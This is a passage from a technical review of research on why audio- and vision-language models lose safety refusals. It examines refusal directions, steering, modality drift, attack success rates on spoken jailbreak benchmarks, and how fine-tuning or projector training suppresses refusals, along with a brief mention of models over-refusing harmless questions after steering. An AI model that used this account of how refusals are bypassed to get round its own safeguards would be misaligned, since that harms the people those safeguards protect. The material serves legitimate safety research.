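| Voxtral | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |

*SARSteer*'s results for its harmless-minus-harmful vector agree with Foo and Lee. The usual refusal direction is harmful minus harmless, so this vector points away from refusal. Adding it should produce more harmful answers, and it did in all five models. *SARSteer* counts this as a failure of steering on speech, but it looks more like the steering worked and pushed the models away from refusal.

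The effect of the refused-minus-answered vector is harder to explain. It should have increased refusals, but harmful answers became more common in four of the five models. *SARSteer*'s combined scores for harmful and harmless requests imply that Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from about 44% to 8%. *SARSteer* suggests that such vectors act as noise, but noise would be unlikely to suppress refusals so consistently. The refused and answered requests may have differed in topic or wording, and the vector would then include those differences too. Some of the refused or answered groups may also have been very small. Qwen3-Omni refused about 92% of the test requests, so it probably answered fewer than ten of the 100 used to compute its vector.

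Removing a direction tests whether refusal depends on it, while adding it tests whether more of it is enough to cause refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal in text models, tests subtraction on harmful requests and addition on harmless ones. When Foo and Lee added their direction to harmless speech at one layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, the refusal margin rose. *SARSteer* added different vectors to harmful speech while the model generated its answer, and judged the whole answer. Even before steering, Qwen2.5-Omni refused every harmful request in Foo and Lee's baseline test but only about 44% of those in *SARSteer*, where the typed sentence asking for steps may have encouraged it to answer.

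The two sets of measurements can therefore both be right, but *SARSteer* overreaches in concluding that hidden states from speech "cannot serve as a feasible operating space for safety steering". Foo and Lee changed the refusal margin using a direction computed from speech. *SARSteer* bases its conclusion on a CKA of 0.06 between harmful and harmless recordings, compared with 0.67 for typed requests. But CKA ignores any constant difference between two groups, and a vector made by subtracting their averages consists of exactly that difference, so we can't infer from the low CKA whether the vector should work.

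*SARSteer*'s successful vector doesn't show that speech activates refusal either, because its effect comes from the typed refusal sentence, while the recording is the same in both runs. Even a vector computed from harmless recordings reduced harmful answers, from 51.6% to 27.6% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 6.8% in Kimi-Audio. The later layers of these models can evidently still produce a refusal when the prompt contains speech, provided something other than the speech pushes them towards it. *SARSteer* didn't test a direction computed from typed harmful and harmless requests, so it doesn't contradict Foo and Lee's finding that such a direction matters for speech.

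### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this in three text models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's request with the one at the last template token before the answer.

Removing the template tokens that follow the request lowered Llama 3's refusal rate for harmful AdvBench requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, and the other two models also refused less. The last token of the request can already attend to all of the request's words, so the drop suggests that the models form much of their refusal while processing the template.

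Next, they measured whether each hidden state $h$ was closer to the average for harmful requests that the model refused or to the average for harmless ones that it answered:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}).$$

A positive score means that the state is closer to the refused harmful requests. The informative cases were the harmful requests that the model answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, harmful requests mostly scored as harmful even when the model answered them. At the last template token, the scores instead depended on whether the model refused, so the harmful requests that it answered scored like harmless ones.

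Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position and added it to harmless requests. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction up to 100%. To tell the two effects apart, they followed each request with a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction made the model more likely to answer "Certainly", as if it now judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", so it seems to make the model refuse without changing its judgement of the request.

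All three audio studies in this section measure hidden states at the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the states encode refusal more than harmfulness. A weak signal there could mean that the model misheard the request, or that it understood the request and failed to refuse. Researchers could separate these cases by also measuring harmfulness near the end of the recording. If a frozen model represented the spoken request as harmful but had a weak refusal signal at the template tokens, misunderstanding would be an unlikely cause. The cause could still be out-of-distribution inputs or a projector that had learned to encourage answers. Researchers would need to test where to measure harmfulness, because the last audio vector may encode only silence.

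### What a frozen backbone rules out

In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh and colleagues froze the audio encoders of Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni and used LoRA to train the language-model backbones on harmless spoken questions. In the most extreme case, Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers to spoken AdvBench requests rose from 4.62% to 87.12%. It had been trained on a quarter of a set of factual questions, chosen because their wording was closest in meaning to harmful requests. One example asked which organisation the 9/11 attackers belonged to. Training on a random quarter of the set raised the rate only to 5.38%.

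After training, another version of Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 65.58% of the AdvBench requests, but its score on a set of reasoning problems fell only from 63.7% to 58.4%, so training didn't simply make the models worse at everything.

Roh and colleagues examined what training had changed inside two of the models. For each model, they averaged the hidden states for requests it had refused before training and subtracted the average for those it had answered. They then measured how far the trained model's hidden states extended along the resulting direction. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, the average fell from about 186 to 34 in a version that gave harmful answers to 20.19% of requests, and to 8 in a version that did so for 32.12%. When they trained the model on a written version of the questions instead, using the same settings as for the first version, the average stayed close to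 its original value and the model gave harmful answers less often than before training.

The measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni are less reliable. Before training, the model answered only one of the 520 requests, so one side of the comparison came from a single example. The signal fell from about 310 to 37 after training on speech and to 42 after training on text, yet the text-trained version gave harmful answers more often (16.35%, compared with 9.42%).

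Roh and colleagues conclude that the trained models still detect harm but no longer refuse. Their evidence that refusal is suppressed is stronger than their evidence that the models still detect harm. The encoder was frozen, so the sound features did not change, but training changed the weights of the backbone that interprets them. Better evidence for detection is that a typed system prompt with an instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced Kimi-Audio's harmful answers from 65.58% to zero. This suggests that the model could still identify harmful requests, although a model that refused everything after reading the prompt would get the same score. Zhao and colleagues measured recognition of harm directly in text models that they had trained to answer harmful requests. Those models began answering new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed.

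This kind of training doesn't change the weights of a strictly frozen backbone, so the later layers that turn a refusal signal into words are the same as before the model gained audio. Any loss of refusals must therefore begin with the vectors that the backbone receives.

A language model whose weights haven't changed can still recognise a request as harmful and fail to refuse it. When Zhao and colleagues gave text models jailbreaks that used misleading templates or strings of optimised tokens, the refusal signal fell, but in some cases the models still represented the request as harmful. The tokens around the request were enough to prevent a refusal. A projector could in principle have the same effect, since its vectors don't have to match any token and are therefore less constrained than the text of a jailbreak.

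## Do refusals return when speech is moved closer to text?

Shifting a model's hidden states for speech towards those for text can greatly reduce harmful answers to spoken requests, but it isn't yet clear that closeness to text is the reason. The out-of-distribution explanation predicts this reduction, because making the hidden states more familiar should restore refusals without new safety training. Guo and colleagues ran the main test on speech, and most of the other evidence comes from images. None of these tests used an audio-language model known to have a frozen backbone.

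### Subtracting the shift

Guo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B, which accept text, images, audio and video. They don't say whether the developers froze the backbones when adding the non-text inputs. Their correction changes the hidden states while the model reads a request, without changing the weights.

They first compute the refusal direction. They give the model the 520 typed AdvBench requests, sort them by whether the model refuses or answers, and subtract the average hidden state for answered requests from the average for refused ones. They do this at every layer, using the last position of the prompt. Directions computed separately from each kind of input were very similar, especially at the last layer, so they use the typed one for everything.

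Next they estimate the modality drift, the average shift away from text described earlier. They use 472 requests from Omni-SafetyBench, which contains each harmful request as text and in many other forms, such as a recording, an image or a video. All the forms contribute to a single drift vector per layer, so the vector that corrects speech also reflects images and video.

They then remove the part of the drift that lies along the refusal direction $r^l$, and subtract a multiple of the remaining vector $g^l$ from the hidden states at every layer:

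$$h^{l\prime}(x) = h^l(x) - \lambda\, g^l.$$

As in the earlier toy example, any refusals that return must come from the way later layers process the corrected states.

A strength of $\lambda = 0.2$ removes a fifth of the average drift at one layer, but each change carries forward into later layers. If the drift were the same at every layer and later layers did not undo the changes, the corrections at five layers would remove all of it, and any further corrections would overshoot.

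With a fixed $\lambda$, stronger corrections generally produced fewer harmful answers, but very strong ones also reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. Guo and colleagues therefore choose the strength separately for each request. They run the model once without a correction and once with a small one of 0.1, and measure how much the small correction increases the refusal component at a middle or late layer:

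$$S^l(x) = \frac{\tilde{h}^l(x)^\top r^l - h_0^l(x)^\top r^l}{\|r^l\|}.$$

Here $h_0$ is the state without the correction and $\tilde{h}$ is the state with it. Requests with a high score get a stronger correction than the rest. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, harmful requests scored much higher than harmless ones, and the harmful requests that the model had originally answered scored higher than those it had refused. We would expect this if the drift had been suppressing a refusal signal that later layers could still compute.

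### Attack success before and after the correction

The table gives attack success rates in percent. For the Omni-SafetyBench columns, an AI judge first decides whether the answer shows that the model understood the request, and only understood requests count. AudioJailBench consists of jailbreak prompts spoken in a synthetic voice, and any answer that isn't a refusal counts as a successful attack.

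| Model | Omni-SafetyBench, speech alone: before | after | Omni-SafetyBench, speech with typed text: before | after | AudioJailBench: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 56.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 25.8 | 49.6 | 17.0 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 57.6 | 14.2 | 35.2 | 16.6 | 45.6 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 20.8 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 14.1 | 26.4 | 16.9 |

These results are evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause of the harmful answers. Before the correction, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B failed to refuse 56.6% of the spoken requests it had understood, and subtracting an average vector couldn't supply words it had missed. A correction that turned answers into nonsense could lower the Omni-SafetyBench rates, because the judge would leave those requests out of the count. But the rates also fell on AudioJailBench, where nonsense counts as a successful attack.

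The results don't show how many refusals the models had lost through speech, because Guo and colleagues don't report rates for the same requests in typed form. If Qwen2.5-Omni-3B answers, say, 30% of these requests when they are typed, a corrected rate of 8.9% would mean that it refuses some spoken requests that it would answer in writing, so the correction would have done more than restore lost refusals.

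### Did removing the drift cause the refusals?

Guo and colleagues also found that attack success rises with drift. But much of this pattern seems to come from comparing different kinds of input. Images have the largest drift, and the models refuse them least. Each kind of input has its own range of drift, and inputs fall within that range largely regardless of whether the model refuses them. Drift therefore seems to be of little use for predicting which spoken requests a model will refuse, although the strong version of the out-of-distribution explanation implies that it should be useful.

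Subtracting the drift is a better test than a correlation because it changes the suspected cause. But Guo and colleagues estimated the drift only from harmful requests. When a model refuses a typed request and answers the recording, the two hidden states differ partly because one came from text and the other from sound, and partly because one leads to a refusal and the other to an answer. The estimated drift is an average of these differences, so it contains both effects.

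Removing the part along $r^l$ eliminates the second effect only if $r^l$ captures it fully. The estimate of $r^l$ may be poor, since most chat models refuse nearly all typed AdvBench requests, which would leave few examples for the answered group. The remaining drift vector could then still contain a component that favours answering, and subtracting it would encourage refusal in general. Computing the drift vector from harmless requests would largely avoid this problem. Guo and colleagues also don't report a control with random vectors of the same size, which Foo and Lee included in their study of the refusal direction.

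MiniCPM-o's results are hard to reconcile with the published settings. For speech with typed text, Guo and colleagues list strengths of 0.00 for requests with a high score and −0.10 for the rest. A strength of zero leaves the model's states unchanged, and a negative strength moves them further from text. Yet attack success for speech with typed text fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the list contains a mistake or the improvement had another cause. They list no separate strengths for speech alone. If they used the same ones there, the fall from 57.6% to 14.2% is also hard to explain. For the two Qwen models, the strength for high-scoring requests is 0.20, so their results fit the explanation better.

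The correction barely affected accuracy on MMAU, a test of questions about speech, music and other sounds. That doesn't show that removing drift has no side effects, because the method mostly leaves harmless requests alone. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the score correctly classified 99.2% of harmful and 99.2% of harmless inputs that combined speech with text, and the harmless ones received a strength of −0.10. Guo and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, though a general push towards refusal would probably affect those first.

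### Correcting the refusal direction itself

Zou and colleagues introduced ShiftDC for image models in 2025. It corrects the part of the shift that Guo and colleagues leave out, by comparing each request with a typed version and removing the difference along the refusal direction. For example, if the refusal component is 10 for the typed request and 4 for the spoken one, a full correction raises the spoken one to 10.

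This is close to the missing test described earlier, in which researchers would measure how much refusal signal a spoken request lacks and then supply it. Guo and colleagues ran ShiftDC on their three models. The table shows attack success rates on spoken requests with ShiftDC, along with its effect on MMAU, again in percent.

| Model | Attack success with ShiftDC | MMAU accuracy, no correction | MMAU accuracy, Guo and colleagues' correction | MMAU accuracy, ShiftDC |
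|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 1.0 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 3.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 10.4 | 77.6 | 76.8 | 71.2 |

ShiftDC nearly eliminated harmful answers in the first two models but ruined their ability to answer questions about sound. Guo and colleagues attribute this to hidden states so unusual that the models produced unstable or meaningless output. The typed versions may also have contributed. Unlike a spoken request, a piece of music has no exact transcript, so the difference between the music and its rough description can include much of what the model needs to answer. The most informative case is Qwen3-Omni, whose attack success rate halved, from 20.8% to 10.4%, while its MMAU accuracy fell by only 6.4 points.

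A low attack success rate can be misleading. Adding the refusal direction to every input reduced the rate for spoken requests to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and 2.6% in Qwen3-Omni. But accuracy on OmniBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about pictures combined with sounds, fell from 32.4% to 15.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 48.8% to 35.6% in Qwen3-Omni. Guo and colleagues attribute the losses to the models refusing harmless questions.

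### Images can land on the wrong side of the refusal boundary

Research on images helps show what a correction has to achieve. Zhang and colleagues studied four image models and treated those with frozen and fine-tuned language models as one group. They computed a direction from typed requests and measured how far they had to push the hidden states of 20 harmless inputs along it before the model refused. They took the median distance as the refusal boundary and measured it separately for text and for text with images, because the direction is the same for both but the distance needed differs.

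In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.56% of harmful typed requests lay beyond the boundary, compared with 42.59% of the same requests with images. This difference fits the drop in the model's refusals described earlier. In LLaVA, an older model with weaker refusals, the share beyond the boundary fell from 31.89% for typed requests to zero with images.

As a control for direction, Zhang and colleagues also pushed 50 harmless image inputs the same distance in three directions. The models refused between 68% and 92% of the inputs when pushed towards the boundary, at most 8% when pushed the opposite way, and at most 18% when pushed at right angles. The low refusal rate at right angles doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who subtract one particular vector at right angles and are mainly interested in harmful requests.

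ShiftDC and CMRM, two methods that shift hidden states without changing any weights, restored some of the refusals. CMRM, from the 2024 paper *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, corrects the average shift between text and images. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the average refusal rate for harmful requests with images rose from 38% to 63% with ShiftDC and 62% with CMRM. Llama-3.2-Vision improved least, from 61% to 65% with ShiftDC and 63% with CMRM, and LLaVA still refused fewer than 40% of the requests with either method. These two methods and two similar ones also reduced average scores on MMBench, a test of ordinary questions about images, by 21% to 32%.

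MMAligner, Zhang and colleagues' own method, raised the average refusal rate to 99.8% and reduced MMBench scores by only about 1%. It uses LoRA to train the model to place harmful image requests just beyond the boundary while leaving harmless ones where they are. This is a good way to repair a model, but a less direct test of why it failed. The training examples mark which requests are harmful, so the model could learn to refuse them whatever had gone wrong. The LoRA additions also change the backbone, so developers couldn't use MMAligner on a model whose backbone must stay strictly frozen.

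For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained only the part that connects images to the language model, using the same 200 pairs of requests. The average refusal rate rose to 70.8%, and MMBench scores fell by about 10%. Changing the input vectors can therefore restore many refusals without changing the language model's weights.

### Replacing image vectors with text tokens

The weak version of the out-of-distribution explanation is that models fail to refuse because they receive vectors that are not in the embedding table. Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), in *ETA*, tested this on image models by replacing every image vector with the text embedding that had the highest cosine similarity to it, so that the language model received only rows of its own table. They write that such models are usually built by training a connector and then fine-tuning the language model, so this was not a test of frozen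 backbones.

The share of unsafe answers to a set of harmful image requests fell by 7%. Some offensive images became related harmful words, which the language model could recognise. Ding and colleagues call this direct evidence that image vectors bypass refusal because they are outliers.

Replacing the vectors also destroys information, which weakens this evidence. An image of a particular weapon might become the word "gun" surrounded by unrelated tokens, and a model with less information about the image may give a vaguer and therefore safer answer. The replacement can also make harm more explicit by turning a visual detail into a word that appears in many refused requests. Either effect could reduce unsafe answers even if the model handled unfamiliar vectors well.

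If being outside the table were the main problem, putting every vector back inside it should have restored most of the refusals, but it didn't. A defender of the explanation could reasonably reply that a long string of disconnected tokens is still unlike any text from safety training, but that gives up the weak version for the strong one, in which the resulting hidden states matter more than the table. Ding and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on images had made the models less safe even without an image in the prompt, and changing the input vectors can't undo that damage.

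A similar test on speech would be easier to interpret. Researchers could compare how often the model refuses when given the original audio vectors, their nearest text tokens or a correct transcript. If the model began refusing with the nearest tokens and could still repeat the request accurately, loss of content would be an unlikely reason for the refusals.

### Narrowing the gap during projector training

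Developers can also bring the vectors closer to text when they first train the projector. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, studied this in image models. They measured the modality gap in several existing models by comparing the means and covariances of image and text vectors at every layer. The share of unsafe answers correlated with the gap both after pretraining (0.78) and after fine-tuning (0.71).

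This pretraining changes only the projector and leaves the image encoder and the language model frozen, so the models at that stage are close to a frozen-backbone design. Yang and colleagues didn't measure safety then because the models couldn't yet follow instructions well. They measured unsafe answers after a second stage, which they describe as training the language model too. The correlation is therefore between a gap that arose while the language model was frozen and unsafe answers measured after it had changed.

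The correlation also comes from very few models. With five independent models, a correlation as strong as 0.78 would arise by chance about one time in eight if the gap and safety were unrelated. The models are not fully independent, since the list of gap values includes two versions of LLaVA-7B that share one pretraining run and two of LLaVA-13B that share another. The 13B models had smaller gaps, but they also have larger language models, which could affect safety in other ways.

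Yang and colleagues then narrowed the gap deliberately. Their method and the one from Guo and colleagues are both called ReGap, but they are unrelated. Yang and colleagues add a penalty to projector training, equal to the average squared distance between every image vector $v_a$ and every token embedding $t_b$ in the caption:

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\|v_a - t_b\|^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\|v_a - \bar{t}\,\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

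Expanding the squares gives the second form, where $\bar{t}$ is the average of the caption's token embeddings. The penalty therefore pulls every image vector towards the same average point, although Yang and colleagues describe it as fine-grained matching. The ordinary captioning objective has to keep the vectors different enough to describe the picture.

The penalty reduced unsafe answers in three models. In LLaVA-7B, the average unsafe rate over seven tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. In ShareGPT4V, a model of similar design, it fell from 39.5% to 30.6%. MiniGPT-4 improved most, from 54.4% to 30.1%, although it could handle only three of the tests. LLaVA's average score on ordinary image tasks fell slightly, from 49.6 to 48.5. These results are better evidence than the correlation because each model was compared with a version that differed only in the penalty. But the penalty could also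 have removed some of the image's content, as nearest-token replacement does.

The tests differ in where they put the harmful content, which matters for speech. LLaVA improved most on a test that pairs a typed harmful request with a related picture, where its rate of unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. In that test the language model reads the harmful words as text, and the image only interferes. FigStep is closer to speech because the harmful words appear as writing inside the image. LLaVA's rate on FigStep hardly changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%, even though its text-only backbone gave unsafe answers to just 0.5% of the requests. ShareGPT4V's rate on FigStep did fall, from 46.9% to 35.1%, so the penalty can help in such cases, but not reliably.

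### Teaching refusal on synthetic audio embeddings

In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to refuse harmful inputs without moving those inputs closer to text. If refusals fail because safety training never covered audio embeddings, adding them to the training should fix the problem. The audio test used Qwen2-Audio, which is probably not a frozen text model with audio added, judging by its results on typed requests discussed earlier.

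Lu and colleagues didn't record any harmful speech for the training. They took the audio encoder's output for silence and treated its numbers $E$ as trainable, while every weight in the model stayed fixed. They then adjusted the numbers until the model, when asked about the content of the audio, gave a chosen harmful phrase:

$$E^{*} = \arg\min_{E} \; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y)\in D} \log p\big(y \mid x,\, P(E)\big).$$

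Here $D$ contains two questions $x$ with their required answers $y$, one about the content and one about the style. $P$ is the projector, so the synthetic embedding takes the same path into the language model as real sound. The embedding doesn't have to match recognisable speech. Each embedding took about 12 seconds to make on a single graphics card, and 97% still produced the right phrase when Lu and colleagues reworded the question.

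The refusal training paired these embeddings with typed instructions that said "this activity" or "this product" in place of the harmful phrase. It is unclear from the paper's equations whether this training changed the language model, the projector or both. A comparison version of the model received refusal training on ordinary typed requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after supervised fine-tuning.

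| Refusal training | Request typed | Request spoken | Instruction typed, harmful phrase spoken | Instruction typed, harmful phrase spoken after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 7.70 | 24.06 | 34.31 |
| Typed requests | 5.05 | 4.82 | 21.40 | 16.45 |
| Synthetic audio embeddings | 3.31 | 2.24 | 1.73 | 1.77 |

The effect of the synthetic embeddings carried over to real audio. Fine-tuning lowered the model's score for speech on AIR-Bench, a test of ordinary audio questions, from 5.47 to 4.87. A version with preference training scored 5.57 and still gave harmful answers to only 3.16% of the requests with a spoken phrase.

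However, the results for fully spoken requests don't support the out-of-distribution explanation. Before any extra training, Qwen2-Audio gave fewer harmful answers to speech than to text, so there was no speech gap to close. Refusal training on typed requests also reduced harmful answers to speech, from 7.70% to 4.82%, without using any audio embeddings.

Safety training on typed requests did little when a harmless typed instruction referred to a harmful phrase in the recording. Adding synthetic audio embeddings to the training reduced harmful answers to these requests from 24.06% to 1.73%. But this training also taught the model to refuse when the instruction and the harmful phrase arrive separately, so the audio embeddings may not explain the whole reduction. A fairer comparison would be to train the model on the same split requests entirely in text, with the harmful phrase in one sentence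 and "this activity" in the next.

Lu and colleagues didn't train Qwen-Audio with synthetic embeddings, though it would have been a better model for the experiment. In their measurements, it gave harmful answers to 12.20% of typed requests and 47.24% of the same requests when spoken.

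## Does the projector's training decide whether refusals survive?

For the frozen-backbone models that refuse nearly all spoken AdvBench requests, the developers trained the audio components, or a prompt placed beside them, to reproduce what the language model already does with text. This fits the idea that a projector's training decides whether refusals survive, but it doesn't prove it, because the papers on these models don't include an experiment that changes only the training objective and then measures refusals.

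### Steering a frozen model through its input

Freezing a language model stops training from changing its weights, but training still makes use of them. Suppose a recording should lead to the answer $y$, and the loss $L$ measures how unlikely the model finds that answer. The training software works backwards from the loss through the frozen layers to find how a small change in each audio vector would alter it. It then uses this information to adjust the projector's weights $\theta$:

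$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_h L,$$

where $h$ is the sequence of projected audio embeddings. Nothing in the formula separates adjustments that help the backbone identify the spoken words from those that push it towards answering.

Prompt tuning is the established way of steering a frozen model with trained input vectors. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant put a short series of trainable vectors in front of each input to T5, a text model, and trained nothing else. On a set of language-understanding tests, this worked about as well as training the whole model when they used the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters. A projector is more flexible because it computes new vectors for each recording, whereas their vectors were the same for every input in a task. Wong, Huzaifah and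 colleagues (2026) likewise describe audio embeddings as a prompt to the language model.

*Model Card for Ultravox* reports that version 0.6 was trained to output the string "((noise))" when a recording is too noisy or contains no clear speech. With Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone, version 0.6 flagged 97.45% of the recordings in a noise test, while version 0.5 flagged none. Llama's weights were frozen in both versions, so unless the test prompt also changed, this specific behaviour must have come from the audio encoder and the projector. If so, training those components could perhaps also make a frozen model answer requests that it would otherwise decline.

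While developing DiVA, Held and colleagues unintentionally produced a version that usually ignored a typed instruction to translate a recording and replied to the recording instead. They had trained this version only to match Llama 3's responses to transcripts, with no separate instructions in the training data. Its output was in the requested language 1.4% of the time, compared with 74% for the full DiVA. Both versions have the same frozen Llama 3, so the difference came from the audio vectors. A typed system prompt that forbids harmful answers might fail in the same way, but Held and colleagues didn't test one.

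They also warn that freezing the language model is not enough to prevent "forgetting". Their own experiment is better evidence for this than SALMONN, which they cite, because SALMONN's language model had LoRA additions and so was not strictly frozen.

### What the training targets contain

Suppose a backbone refuses the typed question "How do I open my neighbour's lock without a key?" and the same question appears as a recording in the projector's training data. The effect on refusal depends on the target that developers pair with the recording:

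| Training objective | Target for the recording | Likely effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | the same question in writing | no direct effect; the projector learns to convey the words |
| Instruction data | an answer by a person or another model | strengthens refusal if the answer is a refusal, weakens it if the answer is helpful |
| Matching the backbone's output | the probabilities that the backbone computes from the typed question | carries over the tendency to refuse |
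| The backbone's own answers | the refusal that the backbone writes to the typed question | carries over the refusal and its wording |

Models that spend much of their training on transcription sometimes repeat a question instead of answering it, so they may neither refuse a harmful question nor help with it. Held and colleagues read a sample of 50 answers to spoken questions and found that Qwen-Audio ignored its instructions and transcribed the question in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for SALMONN. DiVA always followed the instructions.

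With instruction data, developers have to include refusals on purpose. The last two objectives don't require this, because the backbone supplies the refusals itself.

Ultravox's training code, *ultravox-v0_5-llama-3_1-8b / ultravox_model.py*, includes the exact loss for matching the backbone's output. The frozen language model runs twice, once on the text version of the prompt and once on the audio version, with the same answer after each. At position $k$ of the answer it produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, $z_k^{\text{text}}$ in the first run and $z_k^{\text{audio}}$ in the second. The code turns these scores into probabilities and compares them over all $K$ positions:

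$$q_k = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_k^{\text{text}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad p_k = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_k^{\text{audio}}}{\tau}\right), \qquad L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{v} q_k(v)\,\log\frac{q_k(v)}{p_k(v)}.$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much weight unlikely tokens get. The text run is a fixed target, so training changes only the audio side.

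Suppose refusing first tokens have a total probability of 0.95 after the typed question about the lock and 0.60 after the recording. If all other tokens count as a single group, the first position contributes

$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.60} + 0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.40} \approx 0.33$$

to the sum. Training can reduce this only by moving the probability of a refusal after the recording back towards 0.95.

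Training on the backbone's own answers is closely related. If the answers $y$ are random samples from the backbone's distribution $q$ for the typed prompt, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[-\log p(y)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the projector, so with enough samples the two objectives favour the same projector. They differ when developers use only the likeliest answer. Suppose the backbone would refuse a borderline request 30% of the time. Matching its probabilities preserves this, but the likeliest answer is probably a helpful one, and a projector trained on that answer would learn nothing about the other 30%. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, generated answers at a temperature of 0.05, which nearly always selects the likeliest token. (This is a different team from the one behind SEA.)

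The results of both objectives depend on what the training recordings contain. If the backbone would answer every transcript in the training set, training includes no refusals, and a perfect match on that set doesn't guarantee a match on a harmful request. Refusals can then survive only if the projector generalizes from harmless speech to harmful speech.

When every training answer to a harmful recording is a refusal, the projector is never trained on an answer that has started to go wrong. Newer methods could help with this. Cui and colleagues describe two, X-OPD and CORD, that use on-policy distillation, in which the speech model writes its own answer and the text model then scores each token. If the speech model began to explain how to open the lock, those scores could steer it back towards refusing. SALAD, the method in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*,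 combines distillation from text with synthetic data chosen to improve the match between speech and text. These methods are mainly meant to improve accuracy, and it is not clear how much they affect refusals.

### How developers trained the frozen models

The table compares the training of speech input in six models. LLaMA-Omni is the only one whose language model changed.

| Model | Language model | Other parts trained | Training targets |
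|---|---|---|---|
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B, frozen | audio components | transcript embeddings and Llama's final hidden state |
| Ultravox 0.4 | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | projector | Llama's output probabilities |
| Freeze-Omni | Qwen2 7B, frozen | encoder and projector, then a prompt | transcripts, then Qwen2's own answers |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, frozen | projector | Llama's own answers to written descriptions |
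| Llama 3 speech module | Llama 3, frozen | encoder and projector | transcripts, translations and Llama's own answers |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | projector | answers by a larger Llama model |

DiVA's loss has two parts. With $N$ tokens in the transcript and $Q$ audio vectors, they are

$$L_{\text{input}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|t_n^{\text{text}} - t_{Q-N+n}^{\text{audio}}\big\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad L_{\text{output}} = \big\|h^{\text{audio}} - h^{\text{text}}\big\|_2.$$

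The first pulls the last $N$ audio vectors towards the transcript's embeddings. The second compares the final hidden states from which Llama predicts the first token of its answer. Held and colleagues use the second instead of the KL divergence because it takes less computation and made training smoother.

All of DiVA's training data comes from Common Voice, a collection of about 3,500 hours of English sentences read aloud by 93,725 volunteers. Few of these sentences are likely to be harmful requests, yet DiVA refuses spoken AdvBench requests almost as often as typed ones. This suggests that refusal can carry over to speech without many similar examples in training.

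DiVA also inherited an unwanted behavior from Llama 3. When Llama 3 translates text into Chinese or Japanese, it tends to write the result in the Latin alphabet. DiVA does the same with speech, although Held and colleagues never trained it to translate. Refusals could have carried over in the same way.

Ultravox is trained to match Llama's probabilities throughout an answer, not just at the first token. Fixie.ai's code repository, *Ultravox*, describes training only the projector, with the encoder and language model frozen. For version 0.4, this took two to three hours on eight GPUs. In version 0.6, the developers also fine-tuned the encoder but still froze the language model. Version 0.4.1 came between these two, so its language model was almost certainly frozen too. It refused nearly all spoken AdvBench requests, which makes it the third such model, after Freeze-Omni and DiVA, to keep its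 refusals without a transcript.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers in Ultravox's training data by continuing transcripts of ordinary speech recordings. This is true even for the 0.6 versions built on Gemma or Qwen. In those versions, the target probabilities come from Gemma or Qwen, but the words before each position come from Llama. If Llama had helped with a request that Qwen would refuse, Qwen's probabilities would favor refusal mostly in the first few tokens, before Llama had started to help. The model card lists tests of translation, transcription, reasoning and noise detection, but none of safety.

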